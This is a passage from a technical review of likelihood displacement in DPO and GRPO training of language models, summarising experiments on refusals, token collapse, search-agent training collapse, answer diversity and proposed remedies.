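It's also unclear whether displacement caused the excessive refusals. The paper's method, Suan, kept preferred responses closer to their original likelihood and led to fewer refusals of harmless requests, but it both changes the preference loss and adds a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Either change could account for the improvement.

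*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) examined what a model does when a harmful answer has already begun. Attackers exploit this situation by writing the first few words of the answer themselves. After DPO safety training, the tokens that would steer the answer back to safety were less likely than in the original model. Methods based on SFT gave those tokens much more probability. A DPO-trained model can therefore refuse direct harmful requests and still be easier to attack this way.

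Training metrics can also look excellent when behaviour hasn't changed. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to stop a small Portuguese-language model from complying with harmful requests. All three failed. One reached near-perfect training metrics, yet the model refused none of 16 held-out requests. With so few requests, the true refusal rate could be as high as 17%. The result is a reason not to trust the margin, but it doesn't clearly show displacement, because a count of refusals doesn't show which responses gained probability.

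### Responses that nobody labelled

The unlabelled responses that gain probability aren't necessarily worse than the labelled ones. Another wording of the preferred answer is also unlabelled.

Cho and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, and the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses fell steadily. They infer that irrelevant or inconsistent responses gained probability, reasoning that text similar to the labelled pair probably lost it too. That may be right, but the measurement covers only the pair, so it doesn't show whether the responses that gained probability were good or bad.

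Direct evidence of worse output comes from related losses. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to rank lists of four responses about driving decisions. Their loss scores each response by its average log-probability per token and has no reference model. On unseen lists, the model ranked the best response first 99.5% of the time. But when they sampled text from it, almost every answer repeated the meaningless token "textt". At the positions they examined in rejected responses, this token had gained 89% of the probability that other tokens lost.

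When the training was repeated on 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 14 of them collapsed, most onto a single token and some onto forms of one word, such as "crash". These tokens typically started 17 to 39 units of log-probability below the model's most likely tokens, which makes them at least 24 million times less likely. The squeezing effect raises the probability of tokens that are already likely, so it can't explain why the models collapsed onto these ones.

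Li and colleagues traced the collapse to a shift in the hidden embeddings, which training had moved by almost the same vector at every position in both preferred and rejected responses. In the collapsing runs they checked, this vector by itself lowered the average log-probability per token of both responses by 15 to 65 units, but typically changed the gap between them by less than 3. The ranking loss depends on this gap, so it did little to prevent the shift. Adding the vector to an untrained copy of the base model reproduced the collapse, while adding random vectors of the same length did not, which is strong evidence that the shift was the cause.

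In these experiments, standard DPO did not collapse even with three times the usual training. SimPO collapsed under that longer training when it updated all the weights of the Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 base models, but not when it started from an SFT model and followed its official recipe. These results show that unlabelled text can become far worse while a relative loss improves, but not that this happens in an ordinary DPO run. Li and colleagues describe the fall in both likelihoods as routine and not harmful on its own.

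The likelihood of preferred responses was also an unreliable sign of harm. In Gemma-2-9B it rose slightly, even though forms of one word dominated 11 of the 12 saved samples. Ranking accuracy was no more reliable. Across 17 runs on UltraFeedback, the models that ranked held-out responses most accurately had the lowest win rates against the base model, as scored by two public reward models.

Milder damage can reach tasks that the preference data never covered. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on questions about company filings, using a per-token version of DPO with an added SFT term. Most of the pairs preferred a long analytical answer to a shortened one without its figures and dates. The table gives average results over eight runs on three tasks that require an exact format:

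| Task | Training pairs for the task | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in log-probability of the correct answer, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract a company, section and date | None | −0.55 | −0.15 |
| Write a tool call in JSON | 171 | −3.52 | −1.04 |
| Choose one of five labels | None | −30 | −1.47 |

The preferred responses kept almost all of their likelihood, probably because of the SFT term, so this isn't displacement by the standard definition. More than 96% of the margin came from making the rejected responses less likely. But correct answers to the labelling task also lost considerable probability, even though no preference pair had involved them. A loss of 1.47 nats of log-probability per token makes a four-token label about 360 times less likely.

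One-label answers may have worsened most because the model was trained on long answers, and the extraction task may have avoided a similar decline because it shared companies and sections with the training data. Three tasks are too few to confirm either explanation. The experiment also lacked a run without the SFT term, so it's unclear which part of the loss caused the decline.

### Why chat quality often improves anyway

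DPO usually makes models better at following instructions. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey checkable instructions, Cho and colleagues raised the score of Qwen2.5-0.5B from 23.0 after SFT to 25.3 after DPO. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* reports gains from DPO on two chat benchmarks for each of three newer models:

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, before and after DPO (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard, before and after DPO |
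|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base (after SFT) | 12.7% to 15.3% | 16.2% to 29.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 11.2% to 11.7% | 9.8% to 11.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 34.5% to 38.3% | 54.8% to 56.9% |

Benchmark scores don't measure how far the preferred responses fell in these runs. But displacement is common enough under DPO that such gains would be hard to explain if displacement usually ruined a model. Razin and colleagues likewise suggest that it is often benign in general instruction following.

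Im and colleagues found that outlier tokens account for most of the lost likelihood, and they suggest this helps explain how DPO improves answers despite displacement. If one word in a 200-token answer becomes very unlikely, so does the whole answer, even though the model may only have switched to another word at that point.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) report the most thorough study of the question in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss at six settings each. During training they tracked the log-probability of preferred responses on held-out data. They also used a reward model to compare the models' answers to 433 varied prompts with GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers.

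Answers were usually best when the preferred response had a moderate likelihood. For both model sizes, a curve with one bend fitted the relation between likelihood and win probability with about a quarter less error than a straight line. Models whose preferred likelihood fell slightly gave more varied answers and won more often, but they lost this advantage if it fell too far. Maximizing the likelihood of the preferred response and minimizing that of the rejected one wasn't the best approach either.

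Shi and colleagues also found a sign that the probability of preferred responses had fallen too far. With DPO and IPO, answers often began to get worse when the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens began to fall. This entropy is high when the tokens are about equally likely and low when one dominates. Suppose only two tokens matter at some position, and the preferred response's token has a probability of 0.9. As that probability falls to 0.5, the entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, because the two tokens become equally likely. If the probability falls further, to 0.1, the entropy returns to 0.47 bits, but now the other token dominates.

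With the hinge loss, by contrast, entropy kept rising, and the top ten tokens together lost probability to the thousands of tokens ranked below them. Sampling then picks unlikely tokens more often, which can make a model switch languages in the middle of an answer. Two models with the same likelihood for preferred responses can therefore fail differently, one by concentrating probability on the wrong tokens and the other by spreading it across too many.

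These results are correlations. Likelihood changed along with training length and penalty strength, and either could have affected quality directly. The 7-billion-parameter model, the judge and the prompts are proprietary, so other researchers can't repeat the study exactly. Still, it used larger models than most work on displacement, and it found the same pattern with other comparison models, including GPT-4o. The decline at the far end also matches *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which found that DPO, IPO and SLiC all over-optimised in models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

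### Tasks with few correct answers

The shift is less likely to be harmless on mathematics problems. A problem may have many correct solutions, but it has far more wrong ones, so $q$ is likely to be low when probability leaves the solution in the data. Wrong solutions also often copy most of a correct one, and *Smaug* (Pal et al.) linked displacement to pairs of nearly identical responses.

The GSM8K experiment by Pang, Yuan and colleagues is consistent with this. Correct solutions lost likelihood under DPO, and accuracy ended slightly below that of plain SFT. Shi and colleagues found a related pattern on two sets of trivia questions, NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA, where models with a higher preferred likelihood gave more accurate answers. The same models were not the best at open-ended chat. When a question has one short answer, more variety in a model's responses mostly adds errors.

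It's harder to show that the fall in probability itself reduces accuracy. If it does, methods that keep the preferred response's probability high should do better at mathematics. Cho and colleagues compared DPO with three such methods on GSM8K, after training Qwen2.5-0.5B on reasoning data. DPO solved 27.5% of the problems, DPOP 29.0%, and their own method, BDPO, 30.0%, but DPO with an added likelihood term solved 26.9%. These differences could be due to chance, because each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points on the 1,319 test problems and they trained each model only once.

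Chen, He and colleagues compared DPO with NCA, a loss that keeps preferred responses likely, and found much larger gains in school mathematics with NCA. This makes it more plausible that the shift does real harm, although NCA also differs from DPO in other ways. Even in mathematics, the harm is often moderate. The model that Pang, Yuan and colleagues trained with DPO still solved about 60% of the test problems.

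## Does reinforcement learning on the model's own samples have the same problem?

Reinforcement learning can also make correct answers less likely, but it has a safeguard that DPO lacks. It keeps sampling new answers from the model, so if bad answers become more likely, they appear in the samples and training lowers their probability. This safeguard depends on enough fresh samples, and it failed badly in the training of search agents.

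### How GRPO works

Most of the evidence concerns Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that developers often use on problems with checkable answers. For each problem, GRPO samples a group of answers from the current model. A program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each answer its advantage. If a share $c$ of the group is correct, the advantages of correct and wrong answers are

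$$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{c}}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{c}{1-c}}$$

GRPO weights every token in an answer by that answer's advantage. A training step pushes the log-probabilities of tokens with positive weights up and those with negative weights down. GRPO also limits how much each step can change the probabilities.

In GRPO with binary rewards, if two of eight sampled answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The positive advantages add up to 3.46 and the negative ones to −3.46, so correct and wrong answers get equal total weight, much as the two responses in a pair do in DPO. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that GRPO with these rewards is a form of preference optimisation between correct and wrong answers. The gradient from a wrong answer can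 therefore lower the probability of a correct one, as in DPO.

DPO keeps penalising the same rejected response even after it has become very unlikely, whereas GRPO can only penalise answers that the model still gives.

### What fresh samples protect against

The average reward on a problem is the total probability of its correct answers. If a checker accepted only the preferred response in the toy example, the average reward would be 0.10 at the start, 0.15 in outcome A and 0.003 in outcome B. Reinforcement learning would therefore avoid outcome B, even though both outcomes have the same DPO loss.

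In the ideal case of many samples and small steps, penalising wrong answers doesn't harm correct ones as a group. The total probabilities of correct and wrong answers sum to one, so lowering one total is the same as raising the other. It also follows that

$$\nabla_\theta \log P(\text{correct}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \text{ is correct}\big]$$

so a small step that makes correct answers more common also raises their average log-probability. This holds only if the answers come from the model's current distribution, which counts each answer in proportion to its probability.

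Squeezing averages out too. Penalising an unlikely token sends probability to the model's favourite, but penalising the favourite spreads probability out again. If training penalised every sampled token equally, the average change in the logit of token $i$ would be

$$\eta \sum_y p_y\,\big(p_i - \mathbb{1}[i = y]\big) = \eta\,(p_i - p_i) = 0$$

Ren makes the same case less formally, from the model's confidence in its own samples.

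Real training departs from this ideal. A group of eight answers is a small sample, and a single step can still do harm even when the average is zero. Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, point out that whenever the penalised token isn't the most likely one, the most likely token gets the largest boost. With next-token probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, this applies to 30% of sampled tokens. Training also often takes several steps on one batch, so by the later steps the samples no longer quite match the model's current distribution.

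Even in the ideal case, an individual correct answer can lose probability. Suppose a model with one free logit per answer gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.60 and 0.10, and a wrong answer 0.30. One small step on the average reward changes the three log-probabilities in the proportions +0.132, −0.018 and −0.258. The common correct answer gains so quickly that it takes probability from the rarer correct answer as well as the wrong one, which reduces variety even though the total probability of a correct answer rises.

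### Lazy likelihood displacement

Deng, Ren and colleagues looked for displacement in GRPO and defined a broader version of it. Lazy likelihood displacement occurs for a correct answer if, for some small constant $\epsilon \ge 0$,

$$\log \pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y^+ \mid x) < \log \pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y^+ \mid x) + \epsilon$$

When $\epsilon = 0$, this is ordinary displacement of one answer. A positive $\epsilon$ also includes correct answers whose probability rises only a little, so the choice of $\epsilon$ affects how common the effect appears.

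One experiment tested two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on the MATH dataset, and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition. Each model sampled eight answers per problem, and only problems with both correct and wrong answers were kept. The model then took a single GRPO step on each problem and was reset before the next. The experiment measured how much each step changed the average log-probability of the correct answers. In the DeepSeek model, the average fell for a significant share of the problems. In the Qwen models, it rose only slightly for many problems. In the ideal case the average would always rise, so the falls must come from something the ideal case leaves out, such as the small number of answers per problem or the size of the step.

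They then repeated the test with all negative advantages set to zero, so that the model learned only from correct answers. The gains in likelihood were much larger, often several times as large for the problems that had gained least. But higher likelihood didn't bring higher accuracy. After full training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO averaged 41.14% on five mathematics benchmarks and the positive-only version 39.84%. About half of that gap comes from a single AIME problem, so the two methods probably did about equally well.

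### Penalising the correct steps in wrong answers

The correct answers whose probability rose least belonged to problems where the wrong answers were nearly right, or were right but in the wrong format. One problem is to count the odd primes below 30. A wrong answer lists the primes correctly but lists the odd numbers only up to 27, so it misses 29 and counts eight instead of nine. GRPO penalizes every token in this answer equally, including the list of primes, which also appears in the correct answer.

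Deng, Ren and colleagues extend the theorem of Razin and colleagues for long responses to GRPO. Under the same assumptions, a correct answer gains less, or loses, as this quantity grows:

$$|A^-| \sum \alpha^- \langle h^+, h^- \rangle \;-\; A^+ \sum \alpha^+ \langle h^+, \tilde h^+ \rangle$$

The first sum compares the hidden embeddings of its tokens with those in all the wrong answers, and the second compares them with those in all the correct answers. As in DPO, the coefficients measure how similar the prediction errors are. Of the ten problems with the highest scores, five were among the ten with the smallest gains in the DeepSeek model and six were in Qwen-Math, compared with about two expected by chance.

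Their remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), uses the first sum to find the tokens in wrong answers that do most to lower the correct ones, and reduces or removes the penalty on them. In the one-step test, this increased the gain on every problem, while exempting the same number of random tokens helped much less. These are the average scores on the five benchmarks after full training:

| Model | Before | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
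|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.46 | 11.72 | 12.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.06 | 26.96 | 28.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.10 | 41.14 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training set | 19.10 | 37.80 | 39.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.36 | 33.88 | 36.30 |

NTHR scored higher in all five comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. But two of the benchmarks are very small, and the largest gain, on Qwen2.5-3B, comes entirely from five extra correct answers on a set of 40 problems. The one-step likelihood test is stronger evidence for the explanation than the accuracy scores are.

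Other work supports the idea that solutions with wrong answers contain a lot of good reasoning. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) ran SFT on 19,000 solutions that ended in a wrong answer, and the model still improved substantially. It scored only 5 to 10% lower than a model trained on the same number of correct solutions.

### Collapse in search agents

A search agent writes a query, reads the passages the search engine returns, and may search again before answering. Search-R1, a well-known recipe for training such agents, rewards only the final answer. Its GRPO training runs tend to collapse, with the reward falling to zero. Deng, Li and colleagues argue that lazy likelihood displacement is the cause (*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, 2025).

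Let $y_0, \dots, y_T$ be the agent's actions (its reasoning, queries and final answer) and $o_t$ the text that the search engine returns after action $t$. Training doesn't score the returned text, but the agent still reads it, so the log-probability of a whole run is

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_{0:T} \mid x) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, o_{<t})$$

The trajectory-level theorem applies the GRPO result to each action in a correct run and adds up the changes. A fall is more likely when wrong runs resemble correct ones in their hidden embeddings. It is also more likely when wrong runs are unlikely under the model, because the prediction errors are then larger, though this effect is limited because each coefficient is at most 2.

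Both conditions are common when a model searches. By step 140 of training, about 60% of wrong runs began with a query that retrieved the same documents as a correct run, and GRPO penalised those good queries because the final answer was wrong. The search results also differ from what the model would write, and the model's log-probabilities fell with each extra round of searching.

The collapse had three phases. At first, the likelihood of correct runs stayed flat while the reward rose. From about step 60 to step 120, the likelihood fell slowly while the reward kept rising. After step 120, the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and the reward collapsed. Deng, Li and colleagues call this a death spiral, because less likely runs produce larger errors, which lower the likelihood further. In a one-step test on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct between steps 120 and 140, correct runs lost probability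 on more than half of the questions.

The slow decline was probably benign. A rising reward means correct runs were becoming more common as a group, even though each one became less likely. Entropy rose slowly in this period and then shot up before the collapse, whereas squeezing would have lowered it. The model ended up writing random tokens, so the probability had spread out too far instead of concentrating on the most likely token.

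To prevent the collapse, they added a penalty called LLDS. After each update it checks every action in runs with a non-negative advantage. If the action's total log-probability has fallen, it penalises the tokens that fell. Ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 steps in all four models tested, and none collapsed with LLDS. In one comparison on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a penalty weight of 0.01 only delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, while 0.2 prevented it. These are the average shares of exactly correct answers on seven question-answering datasets:

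| Model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 33.6% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.6% | 48.3% |

The 3B base model tended to search only once. A variant with a weaker penalty on the final answer encouraged it to search more and raised its score to 44.0%. The paper reports this as a 45.2% relative improvement, but its scores imply 41%. The GRPO scores come from the best checkpoint before collapse, so part of the gain may be due to longer stable training.

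The results show that preventing likelihood from falling also prevents the collapse. They are weaker evidence that displacement starts the collapse, because the penalty also limits how much the model changes overall. PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, also penalises bad samples but is more stable on the same task, so negative gradients alone can't explain the collapse.

### Squeezing and the loss of exploration

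In mathematics and coding, the more common complaint is that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers too similar. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model can improve on pass@1 but get worse on pass@256 if it keeps repeating the same approach.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, blame squeezing for narrowing the range of problems a model can solve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO on 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 problems and tested them on five sets of competition problems. Average pass@128 fell from 40% to between 36% and 37% for the 1.5B model, but rose from 35% to between 47% and 51% for the 7B model, so GRPO doesn't always cause this narrowing. Before GRPO, the 7B model scored below the 1.5B model, so some of its gain may come from learning to give answers in the expected form.

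SPS alternates GRPO with short stages that train the model to imitate its own earlier samples, with more weight on unlikely ones. SPS had a higher average pass@128 than GRPO in five of the six comparisons. This is only indirect evidence of squeezing, because pass rates don't measure which responses gained or lost probability.

Peng and colleagues tracked the probabilities directly. Under GRPO, the tokens that the model sampled were increasingly its first choices. This happened faster when training used only correct samples and more slowly when it used only wrong ones. These are their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks:

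| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 76.4% |
| GRPO | 41.7% | 76.1% |
| Correct samples only | 39.5% | 72.5% |
| Wrong samples only | 39.5% | 80.3% |
| CaSP | 43.4% | 80.5% |

Training on wrong samples alone did not reduce variety, which suggests that negative gradients are not the main threat to it. CaSP, the method Peng and colleagues propose, changes the updates for both correct and wrong answers at positions where the model is uncertain. In correct answers, it shares part of the probability increase among the model's top few tokens. In wrong answers, it penalises a token more heavily if it was the model's first choice, which spreads probability instead of concentrating it.

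Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, offers a reason why rewarding correct samples also reduces variety. Hidden embeddings mostly point in similar directions, with an average cosine of about 0.6 in the two models measured. Because these similar embeddings pass through the same output layer, an update that rewards a token in one context also boosts it in other contexts, more than it boosts any other token.

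### The case for negative samples

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on MATH by either rewarding only correct samples or penalizing only wrong ones. The models trained only on wrong samples did better than the original models at nearly every number of attempts per problem, and their entropy stayed close to its original level. Training only on correct samples reduced entropy quickly, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B did worse than the original model when allowed more than eight attempts per problem.

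Zhu and colleagues' explanation uses the same softmax rule as squeezing. They emphasise that the rule moves probability to plausible alternatives, while Ren and Sutherland emphasise that the most likely token gains most. Both descriptions are correct, and the outcome depends on which token training penalises. Most sampled tokens are the model's first choice, and when training penalises one of these in a wrong answer, the alternatives gain probability.

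On average, though, rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones have the same effect, so the measured differences must come from small groups and finite steps. They probably arise because, once a model solves most problems, positive-only training keeps reinforcing whichever correct answers it samples, while negative-only training has few wrong answers left to penalise.

The reverse should happen when a model gets almost everything wrong, and one result fits this. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles. Before training, it solved 3.1% of them on the first attempt. GRPO raised this to 34.0%, but a method that gives extra weight to wrong samples lowered it to 0.8%. Negative samples are therefore most useful when the model already answers correctly fairly often.

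Near misses seem to be especially valuable. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that plausible wrong answers taught a model much more than other wrong answers did. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning. This seems to conflict with the finding that nearly correct answers do the most to hold back correct ones. But a near miss contains many correct steps alongside the mistake worth penalising, which is a good reason to penalise individual tokens instead of whole answers.

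### On-policy and off-policy DPO

DPO can also use fresh samples if a judge labels pairs of responses from the current model during training. A small training step changes the log-probability of the model's own samples by close to zero on average. So if the step widens the log-probability gap between preferred and rejected responses in these pairs, the preferred ones rise on average by about as much as the rejected ones fall. This is not guaranteed for pairs written by people or other models.

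Ren cites experiments in which on-policy versions of DPO often performed better than off-policy ones, and attributes this to weaker squeezing. But better performance doesn't show that preferred responses kept their probability. In a simulation with 16 tokens, Ren found that training on random sequences as preferred responses flattened the model's predictions, and that adding random rejected sequences made them more peaked. Because the sequences didn't come from the model, the simulation illustrates the off-policy problem but doesn't test whether on-policy sampling solves it.

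Razin and colleagues found that DPO on a model's own responses made it refuse less, which shows that starting with on-policy pairs isn't enough to prevent the problem. Those pairs were on-policy only at the start, because nobody replaced them as the model changed. Two samples from the same model also tend to be similar, which makes their gradients interfere more.

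## What prevents the drop, and at what cost?

Several changes to DPO keep preferred responses likely, usually by giving them more weight in the update than the rejected ones. Few of these changes control which unlabelled responses gain probability. The drawbacks include discarding data, adding settings to tune, and barely lowering the probability of rejected responses.

The toy example provides a quick check for any new loss. If the loss rules out displacement, it should be higher in outcome B, where the preferred response has become far less likely, than at the start of training. Some of the remedies below fail this check, so any benefit from them must come from how training proceeds.

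### Training on more distinct pairs

Razin and colleagues kept the DPO loss unchanged and filtered the training data. In their refusal experiment, they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, meaning the pairs whose two responses the model represents least alike. Training on this subset prevented the fall in refusal rates. Adding an SFT term to the loss and training on all the pairs also prevented it, but the filtered data raised refusal rates more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results. When they kept more than 15%, refusal rates fell, as they had on the full dataset.

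The filter worked even though the preferred responses still became less likely. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they lost more than half as much log-probability with the filtered data as with all the data. This displacement was benign because the model refused more often, even as the particular refusals in the data became less likely. The low-scoring pairs tend to contain one refusal and one compliant answer, so training on them makes the model favour refusing.

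This is the only remedy here with direct evidence that the freed probability goes to better answers. It takes little compute, but it discards at least 85% of the pairs. That may be acceptable for data with one narrow purpose, but in a general chat dataset it would throw away most of the annotators' judgments. A developer who already has refusal labels could also select the mixed pairs directly, and training on those pairs alone would show how much the score adds.

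### Adding a likelihood term

The most direct way to keep the preferred response likely is to add the SFT loss on it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\big]$$

Cho and colleagues show that the result depends heavily on $\alpha$. They plotted the loss for a pair of responses with reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. When $\alpha$ was 0.01 or 0.1, the loss looked much like DPO's. At 1, it favoured raising the preferred response's probability, and at 10, the SFT term dominated.

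In their 100-pass run on 1% of UltraFeedback, with $\alpha = 1$, the probability of the preferred responses rose towards one and the model moved far from the reference. A hundred passes exaggerate the problem, but as with CPO, once the margin is wide, only SFT on the preferred responses remains, and nothing stops the model from memorising them.

DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues introduced in *Smaug*, adds a penalty only when the preferred response is less likely than under the reference model:

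$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r^+ - \hat r^- - \lambda \max(0, -\hat r^+)\big)$$

While the penalty is active, the preferred response has $1 + \lambda$ times the weight of the rejected one. With $\beta = \lambda = 1$, the loss in outcome B is 2.49, well above the starting value of 0.69. However, the penalty does not rule out a drop. At the same settings, if the preferred response's log-probability falls by one unit, the loss is still lower than at the start as long as the rejected response's falls by more than two.

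DPOP is identical to DPO above the floor, so it can also shift probability elsewhere. Cho and colleagues saw this in a toy task with four prompts. On one prompt, DPOP left the preferred response's probability almost unchanged. On some prompts, both DPO and DPOP failed to suppress responses that were missing from the data. Adding an SFT term worked better, as did their own method, bounded DPO (BDPO).

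On IFEval, the differences were small:

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 |
| DPO with SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 |
| BDPO | 27.2 | 74.3 |

Each score comes from one training run and 541 instructions, so gaps of one or two points could be due to chance. The scores are better evidence that the remedies do no harm than that they help.

### Restoring the missing constraint

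To make their full regulariser affordable, Guo and colleagues merge all the unlabelled responses in PRO into one "hyper response" $\mathcal{H}$, whose probability is easy to compute:

$$\pi_\theta(\mathcal{H} \mid x) = 1 - \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$$

The version for preference pairs then makes three comparisons. The first is the usual one between the preferred and rejected responses. The other two compare each response with $\mathcal{H}$ and treat the two as tied, which penalises any large difference in implicit reward. With equal weights, the average loss in the toy example is 0.69 at the start, 0.58 in outcome A and 1.53 in outcome B. PRO therefore passes the check, and it requires almost no extra computation.

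Any real 200-token response is so unlikely that $\mathcal{H}$ has nearly all of the probability both before and after training. The implicit reward of $\mathcal{H}$ therefore stays close to zero, and the two ties pull each labelled response back towards its own reference probability. This makes PRO similar to NCA in practice. PRO protects the labelled responses but doesn't distinguish a good paraphrase from nonsense, since both are inside $\mathcal{H}$.

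Guo and colleagues accept that PRO can't distinguish between the responses in $\mathcal{H}$. They argue that this matters little because the total probability of $\mathcal{H}$ is fixed at the optimum, which limits how much the probability of any one response can grow, and because most of these responses start out extremely unlikely. The fixed total offers little protection when $\mathcal{H}$ starts with nearly all the probability, because one bad response could still end up with most of it.

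The results are good all the same. Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and reported each method's best score over a range of $\beta$ values:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | MT-Bench | IFEval | ARC (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.7% | 4.87 | 2.4 | 51.5 |
| DPO | 18.4% | 5.52 | 19.2 | 61.8 |
| NCA | 17.2% | 6.03 | 26.4 | 58.6 |
| PRO | 20.2% | 6.06 | 29.0 | 61.3 |

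PRO also raised the probability of preferred responses. When Pythia-6.9B was trained on HH-RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$, its answers grew much longer and its win rate fell under DPO, while answer length and win rate stayed about the same under PRO.

The drawback is a second setting, $\alpha$, which controls the strength of the regulariser and can greatly affect the results. In a test on single responses labelled good or bad, Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the good ones. PRO's win rate was only 5.6% at first, and the model produced repeated, meaningless tokens. Raising $\beta$ didn't fix this, but raising $\alpha$ from 2.5 to 17.5 brought the win rate to 57.2%.

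SquaredPO, from *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, has no extra setting. It follows from the paper's choice of an $f$ whose minimum is at 1. Writing $t = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the method replaces the implicit reward $\beta \log t$ with

$$\frac{\beta \log t}{t}$$

This method is DPO with a $\beta$ that grows as a response becomes less likely. The paper suggests that when a preferred response's probability has fallen, the larger $\beta$ pushes it back towards its reference value. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass through the Reddit summaries, only 4.21% kept losing it in all three later passes, compared with nearly all under DPO.

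The new loss still doesn't rule out outcome B. With $\beta = 1$, the loss is 0.17 in outcome A and practically zero in outcome B, because in B dividing by a tiny $t$ turns the gap between two unlikely responses into a margin of about 344. The coefficient also grows for the rejected response, and it grows more if that response's probability has fallen further.

A likelier reason for the smaller drop is that training on each pair stops sooner. At $\beta = 0.01$, the paper's setting, the margin reaches 24 once the rejected response has lost six units of log-probability, even if the preferred response's log-probability hasn't changed. The gradient is then nearly zero. DPO would need a gap of 2,400 units to reach the same margin.

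The win rates against the starting model, with GPT-4 as judge, fit this explanation:

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO clearly avoids the damage that long DPO training does here. But an unchanged model would score 50%, so this model learned very little from SquaredPO about writing better summaries. The researchers used standard DPO settings and didn't tune them for SquaredPO, which may have limited its results. After one pass, the two methods scored almost the same on AlpacaEval 2 (29.2% and 29.6%) and MT-Bench (7.924 and 7.925).

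### Weakening the push on the rejected response

If similar gradients drag the preferred response down, the simplest fix is to push less hard on the rejected one. *DPO-Shift* multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r^+ - f\, \hat r^-\big)$$

The ratio of preferred to rejected weight becomes $1/f$. The paper proves that, compared with a DPO step from the same model, this changes the preferred log-probability by a positive multiple of $\langle g^+, g^- \rangle$ and a smoothed measure of ranking accuracy by a positive multiple of $\langle g^+, g^- \rangle - \|g^-\|^2$. Both changes are proportional to $1 - f$. On UltraFeedback test pairs, the first expression was positive 71.4% of the time and the second was negative 81.7% of the time. So for most pairs, any gain in the preferred response's probability comes with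 weaker separation of the two responses.

The paper recommends values of $f$ close to 1. With $f = 0.95$, the perplexity of held-out preferred responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 under DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so lower is better. On MT-Bench, which measures chat quality, seven of the 16 ways of setting $f$ beat DPO with Llama 3-8B, and three did with Qwen 2-7B. Values of 0.65 and below did worse than DPO on both models.

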